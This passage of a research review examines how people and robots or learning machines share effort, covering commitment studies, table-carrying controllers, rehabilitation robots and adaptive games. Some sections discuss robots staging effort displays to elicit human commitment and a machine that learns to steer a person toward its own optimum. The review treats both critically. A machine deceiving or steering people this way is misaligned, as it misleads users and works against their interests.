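| Matching | Partners could adapt | 272 | 206 | 66 |
| Matching | Partners could not adapt | 262 | 254 | 8 |

These averages are the midpoints of the published confidence intervals. In both tasks, the gap was significantly larger when participants believed that their partners could adapt. When they believed their partners could not, the gap nearly disappeared in the matching game but remained significant in the drumming task. Being in time with someone therefore seems to create some commitment, regardless of why the two are in time.

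McEllin and colleagues suggest that a partner's effort creates a debt, which people repay. Another of their explanations, that people withdraw effort from a partner who won't cooperate, fits the results of the matching game at least as well. Participants who believed that the partners could adapt made only 10 more presses for the considerate partner than the other group did, but 48 fewer for the inconsiderate one. That looks more like withdrawing effort than repaying it. Including a partner who was neither considerate nor inconsiderate would have helped to distinguish the two explanations.

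It may help if a robot's designers tell people what it can't do. A person who knows that a robot can't hear them has no reason to think it fails to adapt because it is unwilling.

### A robot teacher that slows down or rushes

Vignolo, Powell and colleagues (2021), in *A Humanoid Robot's Effortful Adaptation Boosts Partners' Commitment to an Interactive Teaching Task*, looked for the same kind of response to a physically present robot. Thirty-five people each took turns with the robot, iCub, as teacher and learner. iCub demonstrated a sequence of five movements and showed it again if the person got it wrong. In one half of the experiment, iCub took 39 per cent longer over each movement when it repeated the sequence, and in the other half it took 25 per cent less time. The person then taught iCub a five-letter word by drawing it in the air, and usually had to repeat it because iCub said it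 had not understood. The researchers measured how much the person slowed down for the repeat and how much longer they paused between strokes.

Overall, people did not slow down significantly more for the patient robot than for the hasty one. In the first half of the experiment, both groups lengthened their pauses by an average of 0.35 seconds. In the second half, people whose robot had changed from hasty to patient lengthened their pauses by 0.28 seconds, while people whose robot had become hasty lengthened theirs by only 0.01 seconds. Participants' speed followed a similar pattern.

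This could mean that people stop making an effort when a partner stops, as in the matching game. But Vignolo and colleagues had not predicted that the order would matter, and they say the result needs replicating. The first half gives the cleanest comparison, because each group had seen only one kind of robot, and in that half the patient robot had no benefit.

### Why people might work harder

People probably don't play longer after a long captcha just to make their own wait worthwhile, because the waits were the same in the snake game with an algorithm and made no difference there. The sunk-cost fallacy, the tendency to persist with something because effort has already gone into it, also seems an unlikely explanation, since participants who had solved the captchas themselves did not play longer after the hard ones. But people may be more reluctant to waste someone else's effort than their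 own, which would be hard to distinguish from commitment.

Simple imitation probably doesn't explain the captcha results, because the partner and the participant did different tasks, and participants didn't press any faster after seeing a partner work hard. In the drumming and matching tasks, participants' beliefs about their partners changed how much they pressed, even though the partners behaved the same way.

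A partner's effort may also be a clue that the task is worth doing. Székely, Butterfill and Michael (2024), in *Effort-based decision making in joint action*, tested this explanation against fairness, the wish to do about as much as one's partner. Participants pressed a key to reach an invisible target worth either 1 or 5 points, without knowing which. They first watched a partner, who did know, make its own attempt. The partner pressed many times for 5 points and few times for 1. In one block of trials, the participant's reward always matched the partner's. In the other, it was always the opposite, so a hard-working partner meant the participant could gain only 1 point. All points raised the chance of a bonus, which the two would split evenly.

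| Rewards | Participant's presses after a hard-working partner | Participant's presses after a partner who did little |
|---|---|---|
| Same for both | 280 | 159 |
| Opposite | 232 | 229 |

In the second row, participants would have pressed less after a hard-working partner if they had used the partner's effort only as a clue to their own reward, and more if they had cared only about fairness. On average the 40 participants did neither, which suggests that the two motives cancelled out or that different people followed different motives. Across four experiments with 142 people, Székely and colleagues concluded that fairness is part of the explanation. Székely and Michael (2023) reached a similar conclusion in *In it together*, based on two experiments with 57 people that controlled for competition and for what people might learn about the value of the task.

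Matching a partner's effort out of fairness doesn't always help the pair. When their rewards are opposite, a participant who does this works hard for 1 point and barely tries for 5, which lowers the chance of a bonus for both.

A small change to the opening section's game shows when fairness outweighs the temptation to cut back. Give the person an extra cost of g·(h − m)², so that they dislike any difference between their own effort h and the machine's effort m, with a strength of g. Their best response becomes

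h = (1 − m + g·m)/(1 + a + g),

where a is still the person's effort cost. If g is below 1, the person still does less when the machine does more. If g is above 1, they do more. With a = 1 and g = 2, raising the machine's effort from 0.2 to 0.6 raises the person's from 0.30 to 0.40. Without the dislike of inequality, it would fall from 0.40 to 0.20.

In the captcha experiments, the partner's work did not reduce the participant's, so even a weak sense of fairness could raise effort. When a machine does part of a person's work, the person has a reason to do less, which a sense of fairness must outweigh. The captcha results may therefore be a poor guide to how hard people work with a robot that lifts half of a load.

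Guilt and debt are harder to separate, and none of these experiments does so. Guilt should depend on what the partner expects, and debt on what the partner has already given. An experimenter could separate them by telling participants that a hard-working partner doesn't expect much in return. If participants still worked harder, debt would be the better explanation.

The captchas also don't separate effort from difficulty, as Székely and colleagues acknowledge in *True grit*. People may feel committed because the partner's task was hard, whether or not the partner found it hard. The distinction matters for machines because a task that exhausts people can be easy for a machine.

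### Effort that costs the machine nothing

People can pretend to work hard, but this usually takes time they could have spent on something else, whereas a robot can move slowly, hesitate or show a progress display while giving up almost nothing. The captcha experiments relied on such a display. Nobody was solving any captchas and the asterisks were an animation, so the results are evidence that a display can change people's behaviour even when there is no effort behind it.

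Michael and Salice argue that robots able to make people feel committed could do a lot of good, for example by encouraging patients to take their pills or learners to keep practising. Powell and Michael (2019), in *Feeling committed to a robot*, add that people who feel committed might be more patient with a robot that works badly, and stay alert when one works so well that the job becomes boring. Alertness is valuable because people who put in effort also catch a machine's mistakes, as the opening section showed. But none of the experiments here tested whether people notice more of a robot's errors when it seems to be trying hard.

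A slow demonstration can also help a partner learn, whether or not it takes the robot any effort. *An adaptive robot teacher boosts a human partner's learning* (2019), an earlier study with iCub, found that people learned movements better and considered the robot more helpful when it slowed down when repeating them.

A delay is harder to justify when its only purpose is to show effort. In the snake game with iCub, participants waited about 12 seconds longer with the long captchas than with the short ones, but played only about 9.5 seconds longer.

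The more serious objection is that such displays mislead. Michael and Salice discuss a related complaint, that robots can't really commit to anything. They reply that people can feel committed without believing anyone has made a promise. A man who picks up a ball while tidying may feel he ought to play fetch because his dog comes running, although he has promised the dog nothing. This explains how the feeling could arise, but not whether it would be justified, and Michael and Salice deliberately leave open whether people would be right to think a robot capable of commitment. The dog also does want to play, whereas a robot that pretends to struggle makes people think it needs help when it doesn't.

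The extended game shows who could gain from the pretence. Suppose the person compares their own effort with the effort the machine displays, s, instead of the effort it makes, m, so g·s replaces g·m in the formula. Let both effort costs and g equal 1, and let m = 0.2.

| Effort the machine displays | Person's effort | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, the true amount | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
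| 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.11 |

Exaggerating the machine's effort on the display gets more of the work done and lowers the pair's combined cost, but leaves the person slightly worse off. The costs include effort and the unmet part of the target, but not the person's discomfort about inequality. If the company that runs the machine bears the machine's costs, it has a reason to exaggerate.

Designers can have robots ask for help without pretending. The household robot truthfully explained that it couldn't use scissors, and the person then agreed to help. A robot could likewise slow down only when that makes its movements easier to follow, or show how much work it really has left. A display of effort might not work once people knew it was staged. The algorithm experiment suggests this, but its participants knew only that their partner was a program, not that the captcha-solving was an animation.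 An experimenter could test this by telling some participants that the robot's delay is artificial and seeing whether they still play longer.

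## Robots that share a physical load

When a person and a robot carry a table together, the person can feel through the table how hard the robot is working, and the robot can sense the person's force in the same way. Both can therefore adjust their share of the effort from moment to moment without speaking. Effort here mostly means force, or physical work, which is force multiplied by the distance moved.

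### Many ways to push the same table

Suppose a table on casters needs a forward push of 30 newtons, about the force needed to hold up a 3-kilogram bag. A person at one end and a robot at the other can supply 15 newtons each, or either can supply all 30, and the table moves the same way. The person could also push with 40 newtons while the robot pushes back with 10, but each would waste 10 newtons squeezing the table.

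In *The role of roles*, Mörtl, Lawitzky and colleagues (2012) worked out where this freedom comes from. Each partner holds the table with one hand and can push it lengthwise or sideways, which makes four forces. But a table on a floor can move in only three ways: lengthwise, sideways and by turning. That leaves the partners one free choice, how to divide the lengthwise force. They have no such choice when moving the table sideways or turning it, because each has to steer its own end.

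A single number s can describe the division. If the table needs a lengthwise force F, then

- the person supplies F × (1 − s)/2
- the robot supplies F × (1 + s)/2

The value s describes how a person and a robot share the lengthwise pushing. They push equally at s = 0, the robot does all of it at s = 1, and the person does all of it at s = −1. When s is above 1 or below −1, they push against each other. Mörtl and colleagues call these divisions of effort "roles", and they built three versions of a robot that handled roles differently.

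The constant robot always did half of the lengthwise pushing. The gradual robot started by leaving all of it to the person. It took on more while the person pushed in the expected direction or did nothing, and less when the person pushed against it. If the person did nothing, it went from doing none of the pushing to all of it in ten seconds. For a given force, its share fell twice as fast as it rose, so that an uncomfortable partner could stop the robot quickly. The stepwise robot followed a similar rule but switched between doing none, half and all of the pushing.

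Eighteen people each worked with a person-sized robot to move a 44-kilogram table around a cluttered laboratory. They parked the table in four marked places and brought it back, using one hand and without talking. Each person did this three times with each version.

| | Constant | Gradual | Stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | Slower | Fastest | Slower |
| Person's work | Middle | Least | Most |
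| Robot's work | Least | More | More |
| Total work on the table | Middle | Least | Most |
| Time and force spent pushing against each other | More | More | Least |

Mörtl and colleagues conclude that a gradually changing role is objectively better than a constant one, but the comparison doesn't show that the changes themselves helped. The gradual robot spent most of its time near maximum effort, while the constant robot never did more than half. A robot that did all the lengthwise pushing from the start might have saved people as much work.

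They also conclude that people preferred the constant robot, but the evidence for this is even weaker. They report no significant difference in people's ratings of the constant and gradual robots. People found the stepwise robot more physically demanding and less comfortable than either of the others. They did feel more in control of the table with the stepwise robot than with the gradual one, perhaps because they could tell when the stepwise robot changed roles.

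The gradual robot's rule also treats a person's not pushing as agreement to do less, so someone who stops pushing soon has no lengthwise pushing left to do. This is convenient for moving furniture but a problem when the person is supposed to be practising. Mörtl and colleagues suggest the stepwise robot for training because people mostly went along with the gradual one and seldom took the initiative.

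### Leading a person or giving way

A person and a robot carrying a table also have to agree on which way to turn it. *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017) considers a person and a robot called HERB taking a table out of a room. The pair works better if HERB faces the door, because its forward-facing sensor then has a better view of the door. A person who doesn't know this may turn the table the other way. If the two turn it in opposite directions, it doesn't move.

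Nikolaidis and colleagues had HERB find out how readily the person changes plans before deciding whether to insist on its own plan or follow the person's. In their model, a person who has seen the robot pursue a different plan switches to it at the next step with probability p, which they call adaptability and which ranges from 0 (never switches) to 1 (switches at once).

HERB starts with no idea of p and considers five values equally likely: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The average is 0.5. If the person then refuses to switch, HERB multiplies the probability of each value by 1 − p, the chance of a refusal, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. The average falls to 0.25, and after a second refusal to about 0.17. If the person had switched the first time, it would have risen to 0.75. (These figures leave out the small allowance the model makes for random actions.)

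Whether to insist also depends on how much better HERB's plan is and how much a delay matters. For illustration, suppose HERB's plan is worth 20 points and the person's is worth 15, and that a step lost to disagreement reduces the value by a tenth. If HERB gives way now, the pair gets 15. If it insists once more and then gives way, the pair can expect

20 × p + 13.5 × (1 − p),

which is more than 15 when p is above about 0.23. HERB should therefore hold out after one refusal and give way after two. The actual planner looks further ahead, but it behaves much like this. In one of the published simulations, HERB gave way to a person who never switched after two steps.

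The model assumes that people react to the last three steps. In a pilot study with 30 people, the researchers assumed a memory of only one step. In 23 per cent of cases, the person and HERB switched to each other's plans at the same moment, and HERB then mistook the person's return to their own plan for adaptation.

In the main experiment, people recruited online clicked buttons to turn the table and watched videos of the result. The researchers kept only the 69 who initially preferred the worse plan. One version of HERB always insisted on the better plan, so everyone working with it had to switch. A second swapped roles with the person to learn their preference, and a third used the model. With the third version, 57 per cent of people switched to the better plan, compared with 26 per cent for the version that learned preferences (p = 0.036). People also trusted the third version more than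 the one that always insisted, though the difference was only just significant (p = 0.048), and they were not measurably more satisfied with it.

The comparison of 57 and 26 per cent is based on only 46 people, none of whom felt any force. But *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017), an overview of this research, reports the same pattern in three settings: moving objects together, passing each other in a corridor, and sharing control of a robot. In each setting, pairs did better when the robot accounted for the person adapting to it than when it only adapted to the person, and people trusted the robot about equally in both cases.

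In two follow-up experiments, most people who had refused to adapt to HERB refused again. In the first, 43 people repeated the table task after HERB had reset its estimate. Those who had refused to switch now trusted HERB more than at the start, but only 13 per cent of them switched the second time. In the second, 58 people did the table task and then had to pass HERB in a corridor. Of those who had refused to adapt in the table task, 79 per cent refused again in the corridor. One of them explained that HERB "would eventually figure it out".

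The model treats adaptability as a fixed trait, but these people had learned from HERB that holding out works, because it gave way to them. The household robot that bargained over chores similarly rewarded people for refusing. Half of those who had switched in the table task also refused in the corridor, some because they thought they were on the correct side. A robot that works with the same person for months would need to consider what its concessions teach that person, as well as their immediate benefit.

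### Robots that work out how a person pushes

HERB estimates whether a person will change plans, while the robot in *Differential game theory for versatile physical human–robot interaction* (Li, Carboni and colleagues, 2019) estimates how much force the person applies in response to an error in the movement. The person moves a handle on the robot's arm to a target, and the robot can push the handle too. Drnach and Ting (2019) explain in *Ask this robot for a helping hand* that the robot compares the movement it predicted with the actual movement. If the handle moved less than predicted, the person is probably pushing less than the robot had estimated.

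A differential game is a game in which the players act continuously instead of taking turns. The robot's reply is easiest to see in a simplified version that ignores the handle's inertia. Suppose each partner moves the handle towards the target at a speed proportional to the remaining distance, and let h and m be the person's and the robot's strength of response. The distance then shrinks at the rate h + m. At each moment the robot pays the square of the distance, plus its effort cost b times the square of its own contribution. Starting from a distance of 1, its total cost is

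(1 + b·m²) / (2(h + m)).

A larger m gets the handle to the target sooner but costs more effort. The cost is lowest at

m = √(h² + 1/b) − h.

With b = 1, the robot's best response looks like this:

| Person's strength of response | Robot's best response | Combined |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.82 | 1.02 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 2.24 |

As in the basic effort game, the robot does more for a weak partner and less for a strong one because the partners' efforts are again substitutes. In this version, it never pushes against the person unless a designer changes how it values error. According to Drnach and Ting, a robot that tolerates some error leaves part of the task to the person, and one that tries to increase error moves the handle away from the target, as an opponent would.

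In simulations, Li and colleagues' controller coped with partners whose strength changed slowly and with partners who were very erratic. In experiments with healthy people, it helped more when they were too weak to finish the movement, and shifted from helping them to competing with them as they improved. Li and colleagues report that the robot and the person could do the task with minimum effort. The wrist robot in the opening section uses the same type of controller. Hafs and colleagues also assumed that people plan only a short way ahead, and found that the interaction stayed stable for every participant.

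These robots look for a Nash equilibrium, which works less well when the partners have different targets. In *Modeling and analysis of pHRI with Differential Game Theory*, Franceschi, Beschi and colleagues (2023) simulated a person trying to move an object to 1 metre and a robot trying to move it to 0.5. If both give their targets equal weight and are equally strong, the object stops halfway between the two. Neither gains by easing off alone, so both can keep pushing towards their own targets indefinitely without moving the object any further.

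The proposed alternative to the Nash controller is a cooperative controller, which minimises a weighted sum of the two partners' costs. The partners settle on a shared target between their individual targets, with the weight determining whose counts for more, and both stop pushing once they reach it. In one set of simulations, the person was better off with this controller than with the Nash controller only when the person's costs had a weight above about 0.6. Lowering the penalty on the robot's effort made the robot contribute more and the person less, without moving the shared target. With the Nash controller, the same change also moved where the object came to rest.

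The person has to cooperate too. Franceschi and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people acting alone tended towards the cooperative solution but pairs of people tended towards a Nash equilibrium. Those pairs could not talk to each other, or worked with machines programmed not to cooperate. Franceschi and colleagues ran preliminary tests with a real robot, using a trained operator and giving the robot the person's target in advance.

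### Unequal responsibility

Carriers also have to stay the right distance apart and keep the load clear of obstacles. Any of them can step aside to do this, as long as someone does. *Non-Normalized Shared-Constraint Dynamic Games for Human-Robot Collaboration with Asymmetric Responsibility* (Pustilnik and Borrelli, 2025) presents a method that lets a designer choose how much of this job falls to the person.

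The method has each partner weigh its own convenience against a penalty for breaking a shared rule. The usual approach applies the same penalty to both partners, but this one applies a fraction α of it to the person and the rest to the robot. Suppose the partners must close a gap of 1 metre between them, and each one's effort is measured as the square of the distance it moves. The person then moves α metres and the robot moves 1 − α. With α = 0.5 they move half a metre each, and with α = 0.05 the person moves 5 centimetres and the robot 95.

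Each of these divisions is an equilibrium. If the robot has moved 95 centimetres, the person has to move the last 5 and has no reason to move further. The same holds for any other split. The task does not determine the division, so someone has to choose it, as with the lengthwise force on the table.

In the simulations, a person and a robot carried a 3-metre load across a plane. With α = 0.05, the person walked straight to their destination while the robot took a long detour to stay out of the way. With α = 0.5, they shared the effort more equally. When there was an obstacle, this setting gave the person a complicated path that Pustilnik and Borrelli doubt anyone could follow reliably in real time.

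These simulations penalized both partners' effort equally, although the robot could move twice as fast and accelerate five times as hard. The uneven split therefore came from the designer's choice of α, not from a lower penalty on the robot's effort. An uneven split seems sensible if effort really is easier for the robot, but then it would be clearer to lower the penalty on the robot's effort. A better argument for a small α is that people don't pay close attention to such rules while they walk, so a robot that relies on them to do half the avoiding could cause an accident. Pustilnik and Borrelli have only simulated the person so far.

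### How a helpful robot can make people slack

A robot that does most of the work may suit someone moving furniture, but in physical therapy the patient's effort is part of the treatment. Slacking is the automatic drop in a person's muscular effort when a machine supplies force. *Guiding Co-Adaptation in Physically interacting Human-Robot Teams* (Flipse, 2021) credits Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer with the hypothesis that a robot could impair how people learn movements if it encourages them to reduce their effort or attention.

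Slacking doesn't have to involve laziness, or even a decision. Imagine a patient and a robot lifting an arm together, again and again, toward a target that takes a force of 1. After each attempt, each partner keeps most of its last force and adds something in proportion to the error that remained:

- person's next force = 0.9 × last force + 0.2 × error
- robot's next force = r × last force + 0.2 × error

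The error is 1 minus the sum of the two forces. The person's retention factor is 0.9, so with no error to correct, their force would drop by a tenth at each attempt. The robot's designer chooses its retention factor, r.

If both start from zero and r = 0.99, the person's force rises to 0.37 by the sixth attempt, then falls to 0.12 after about 50 attempts. The error shrinks at every attempt, so a therapist who watched only the movement's accuracy would see steady progress.

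The forces settle where each partner's correction exactly replaces what it loses. For the person, this means that 0.1 × force = 0.2 × error, so the force is twice the error. The robot's force is 0.2/(1 − r) times the error. Since the two forces and the error add up to 1,

error = 1 / (1 + 2 + 0.2/(1 − r)).

| Robot's retention factor | Person's force | Robot's force | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
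| No robot | 0.67 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.87 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

When a person and a robot carry a load together and both reduce their effort, the one that does so more slowly ends up carrying the load. A robot that never reduces its effort ends up carrying all of it, however strong the person is.

These forces are the same as the Nash equilibrium of the basic effort game if each partner's effort cost is (1 − retention factor) ÷ gain, where the gain is the 0.2 that multiplies the error. The person's effort cost is then 0.5, and the robot's is 0.05 when r = 0.99 and 2.5 when r = 0.5. Two partners who only correct errors and gradually relax can therefore end up using the same forces as two players who calculate their choices. A designer who chooses how quickly a robot relaxes is also choosing its effort cost, perhaps without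 realising.

### Helping only as much as needed

Assist-as-needed control is the standard remedy. The robot keeps reducing its help unless errors show that the person needs it. In this model, that means the robot's retention factor, r, is well below the person's. With r = 0.5, the person supplies 0.59, close to the 0.67 they would supply alone.

The help also fades as the person recovers. Suppose the person's retention factor improves from 0.9 to 0.95, so they could supply 0.80 without the robot. With r = 0.5, the person's force rises to 0.74 and the robot's falls from 0.12 to 0.07. With r = 0.99, the robot still supplies 0.80 and the person only 0.16, leaving much of the recovery unused.

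Getting more effort from the person makes the movement less accurate. At r = 0.5 the error is 0.29, nearly seven times as large as at r = 0.99 and only a little smaller than with no robot. This trade-off is unavoidable in this model because the person's force is always twice the error, so a robot that removes the error also removes the effort. Drnach and Ting describe giving people less help than they need as a way to keep them engaged, and the model suggests why this might work. It also suggests a limit, since a patient who can barely lift an arm may get too little help to complete the movement.

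Besides responding to error, real people may try harder because a therapist encourages them or because they know how the robot will respond. Flipse tested two ways for a robot to respond, with 18 people who had to keep a steering wheel on a moving target. An assist-as-needed robot reduced its effort when the person did more and raised it when the person did less. A mirroring robot raised its effort when the person did. Like Li and colleagues' controller, both robots estimated the person's strategy and responded with a Nash equilibrium, using only the movement of the wheel.

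People steered more accurately with either robot than alone, and most accurately with the assist-as-needed one. But they had a smaller share of the control with that robot than with the mirroring one, according to both the robot's estimate and their own reports. Flipse recommends the mirroring robot to designers who want people to stay involved. The result fits the opening section's comparison between a machine that fills the gap and one that matches the person. The mirroring robot has the same drawback as the matching machine when people can't contribute much.

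A person's share of the effort can fall without any slacking, because the robot may push harder while the person pushes as hard as before. Measuring the person's own force with and without the robot would show whether they are doing less. In principle, even an assist-as-needed robot gives people some reason to do less, and the strength of that reason depends on how quickly and fully the robot helps.

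People may also use a robot's help to go faster rather than to rest. Flipse cites an experiment in which people drove about 7 kilometres per hour faster when the steering wheel guided them, and the extra speed reduced the guidance's potential safety benefit.

None of these experiments shows that assist-as-needed control helps patients recover. Li and colleagues tested healthy people, and Flipse measured how well people steered with the robot, not what they could do afterwards without it. Jarrassé and colleagues describe clinical evidence that stroke survivors regained movement only when they actively tried to move. That evidence supports keeping patients working, but it doesn't show that assist-as-needed control does this better than a therapist's encouragement, a harder exercise or a robot that resists. A fair trial would give two groups of patients the same number of movements, with steady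 help for one and fading help for the other, and then test both without a robot some months later.

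## Experiments in which a person and a machine adapt to each other's costs

Nobody knows exactly how much a therapy patient minds effort or error, so it is hard to check whether a patient and a robot have reached the equilibrium that a model predicts. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving people a cost to minimise. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023) did this in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, using three online experiments with 20 people each. They used the same game throughout and changed only how the machine learned, and the pairs reached very different outcomes.

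### A bar to shrink and a hidden partner

Each participant moved a cursor left and right to try to keep a black bar as small as possible. The cursor's position was the person's action h, from −1 at the left edge of the window to 1 at the right. A machine set a second number, m, which the person never saw. The bar's height depended on both h and m, so it could grow while the cursor stood still. In some trials the program secretly swapped left and right so that people could not memorise a good position. A session took 10 to 14 minutes.

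The costs were

- person: ½h² + (7/30)m² − (1/3)hm + (2/15)h − (22/75)m + 12/125
- machine: ½m² + h² − hm

Holding a mouse on the left is no harder than holding it on the right, so neither action is effort in the everyday sense. The researchers chose the formulas to keep the possible equilibria far apart. The machine's cost is lowest when both actions are 0, and the person's is lowest when h = 0.1 and m = 0.7, so their interests differ but are not directly opposed.

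We find the best responses as in the opening section's game. With m fixed, the person's cost changes with h at the rate h − m/3 + 2/15, which is zero at the best response, h = m/3 − 2/15. With h fixed, the machine's cost changes with m at the rate m − h, so its best response is to copy the person, m = h. Both equations hold only at h = m = −0.2, which is the Nash equilibrium.

If the person leads and the machine copies, m equals h, and the person's formula simplifies to 0.4h² − 0.16h + 0.096. This is lowest at h = 0.2, the human-led Stackelberg equilibrium. The table adds two outcomes from the later experiments, with costs calculated from the formulas.

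| Outcome | Person's action | Machine's action | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Human-led Stackelberg equilibrium | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Third equilibrium, explained below | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Machine's optimum | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |
| Person's optimum | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.185 |

All three equilibria are wasteful. If the person played 0.1 and the machine 0.2, their costs would be 0.058 and 0.010, each lower than in any of the first three rows.

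### The speed of the machine's learning

In the first experiment, the machine updated its action 60 times a second, each time moving a fixed fraction of the way towards the person's action. Each person did two 40-second trials at each of seven fractions, from 0 to 1. At the smallest fraction, people ended up close to the Nash equilibrium. As the fraction increased, they shifted towards the human-led Stackelberg equilibrium, and at the largest fraction their average action was not significantly different from it.

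Suppose a person nudges the cursor to the right and watches the bar for half a second. If the fraction is 0.003, the machine takes almost 4 seconds to close half of the gap, so the bar shows little more than the effect of the person's own movement. If the fraction is 0.1, the machine closes half of the gap in about a ninth of a second, and the bar shows the effect of both movements. The person then looks for the lowest point along the line m = h, which makes them the leader and the machine the follower, even though they can't see the machine.

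The slowest setting proves little by itself. Its fraction was 0, so the machine stayed at its Nash action, where the researchers had set it, and the person only had to find the best response. The shift at faster settings is better evidence. If people had adjusted only to the effect of their own movement, with the machine's action held fixed, the machine's speed would not have changed where the pair could settle. People must have responded to the whole change in the bar, including the part the machine caused.

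When the machine learned fast, the pair reached a different equilibrium, where the person's cost was 44 per cent lower and the machine's was unchanged. In the opening section, a partner gained by committing first. A machine that reacts at once gives the person that advantage, even if neither of them has announced anything.

### A machine that models the person

In the second experiment, the machine followed a rule of the form m = L × h + a constant, and revised L after every pair of 20-second trials. The two trials in a pair differed only in the constant. By comparing the person's typical action in each, the machine estimated R, the distance the person moves for each unit that the machine moves. It then chose the rule that would minimise its own cost if the person kept reacting that way. This requires (m − h) + R(2h − m) = 0, which gives

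L = (1 − 2R)/(1 − R).

The machine began by copying the person, so L was 1. A person who responds optimally to a copying machine has R = −0.2, meaning they move down by 0.2 when the machine moves up by 1. The machine's best L is then 1.17. That changes the person's R to −0.35, which raises L to 1.26, and so on until the values settle at L = 1.35 and R = −0.54.

At that point each partner is right about how the other reacts, and each partner's rule is the best reply to that reaction. Economists call this a consistent conjectural variations equilibrium, where a conjecture is a player's belief about how the other will react. It must meet more conditions than a Nash equilibrium of actions.

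After ten rounds, the person's average R did not differ significantly from the predicted value. Their actions had moved in the predicted direction but fell short of the equilibrium (p = 0.02). In theory, the change lowers the person's cost from 0.080 to 0.060 and more than doubles the machine's, from 0.020 to 0.043.

A machine that studied how its partner reacted did worse than one that only copied. This is probably because in each round it treated the person's way of reacting as fixed, when it depended partly on the machine's own rule. As soon as the machine changed its rule, the person reacted differently, and its estimate of those reactions was out of date.

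### Steering a person through a response rule

In the third experiment, the machine adjusted its rule without modeling the person. It played m = L × h in pairs of trials with slightly different values of L, compared its cost in the two trials, and moved L toward the value that gave the lower cost. This method accounted for the person's reaction because the person could respond to each new rule before the machine measured its cost.

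| Machine's rule, L | Person's best response | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (copying) | 0.20 | 0.020 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.005 |
| 5/11, or about 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 (staying at 0) | −0.13 | 0.018 |

With L = 5/11, the person stops exactly where the machine's cost is lowest, at h = m = 0. From there, a small move to the left would by itself lower the person's cost at a rate of 2/15. But it would also lower the machine's action, m, by 5/11 as much, and the person's cost rises at a rate of 22/75 as m falls. Since 5/11 × 22/75 = 2/15, the two effects cancel. The bar grows whichever way the person moves, so they stay there.

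By the tenth round, neither the person's action nor the machine's cost differed significantly from the machine's optimum, although L had not quite reached 5/11. But the p-values were only about 0.07, and the published test statistics and effect sizes for this experiment fit about ten data points better than twenty, so the tests could easily have missed a remaining gap. The shift away from the starting point was large and clear. Chasnov and colleagues found the same pattern when they started from L = 0, when they gave the machine other optima, and when they repeated all three experiments with different cost formulas.

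The person's cost rises by a fifth compared with the copying machine, from 0.080 to 0.096, but it remains well below its level at the Nash equilibrium. In a task with shared effort the harm could be much greater. Take the opening section's game with both effort costs equal to 1. The machine would do best if the person supplied the whole target and it supplied nothing. Suppose it follows the rule m = L × (h − 1), which means that it pushes against the person whenever they supply less than 1. The person's best response is then

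h = (1 + L)²/((1 + L)² + 1).

| Machine's rule | Person's effort | Machine's effort | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Nash equilibrium | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| L = 2 | 0.90 | −0.20 | 0.90 | 0.13 |
| L = 9 | 0.99 | −0.09 | 0.99 | 0.02 |

The machine leaves almost all the work to the person, because it would spoil the work if the person did not do it. A person would do better to switch the machine off and work alone, at a cost of 0.50, but the participants in the experiments could not do this.

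The participants could in principle have resisted by raising the machine's cost whenever it moved L in a direction they disliked. Chasnov and colleagues saw no sign of this and suggest that limits on people's and machines' computing power may explain why. Resisting may also have been too hard, since people would have had to work out in 20 short trials that something invisible was learning from them. The people who carried a table with the robot HERB did learn that holding out worked, but they could see what HERB was doing. Steering might therefore work less well on someone who knows the machine and uses it for months.

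### Showing people more of their own costs

If people make mistakes because of what they can't see, a better display might help. *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (Isa, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested two displays with 30 people each. In the main version of the game, the person set two numbers by moving a cursor in two dimensions, and the machine set two of its own. One group saw a circle whose size showed their current cost. The other saw a grid of 49 shaded dots around the cursor, where lighter dots marked positions with a lower cost. The machine learned at one of five speeds.

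With the circle, the outcome shifted from near the Nash equilibrium to near the human-led Stackelberg equilibrium as the machine got faster, much as in the one-dimensional game. The trend was similar with the dots, but the outcomes were closer to the Nash equilibrium overall, which is worse for people.

The extra information was accurate but easy to misuse, because each dot showed what the person's cost would be if they moved there and the machine stayed where it was. A person who follows the lighter dots is therefore treating the machine's action as fixed, as in the definition of a Nash equilibrium. When the machine reacts quickly, the shade at a promising spot no longer matches the dot by the time the cursor gets there. Isa and colleagues suggest that people relied on the dots when the machine was slow and on the shade at the cursor when it was fast.

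The displays may not account for the whole difference. The program recorded 60 samples a second with the circle and 24 with the dots. If the machine also updated once per sample, as the published algorithm implies, it learned two and a half times more slowly with the dots at the intermediate settings. Slow learning alone pushes people towards the Nash equilibrium. Running both displays at the same rate would show whether the sampling rate contributed to the difference.

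### An algorithm that finds the person's optimum

The steering machine measured its own cost and lowered it. Helping a person is harder because the machine has to lower the person's cost without observing it. *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum* (Isa, Ratliff and Burden, 2025) presents a way to do this by observing only the person's actions. In the simplest version, the cost was ½h² + ½m², where h is the person's action and m is the machine's, so it was lowest when both were 0. The person saw the cost as the size of a circle, and the machine had no information about it.

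The machine stores an estimate of the best pair of actions and tests it in two trials. For example, the estimate might be 0.4 for the person and 0.5 for the machine.

1. It holds its action at 0.5. The person moves to 0, and the machine takes 0 as its new guess for the person.
2. It plays m = h − 0.4 + 0.5, so that its action moves with the person's. The person now minimises h² + (h + 0.1)² and settles at −0.05, which takes the machine to 0.05. The machine adopts 0.05 as its new guess for itself.

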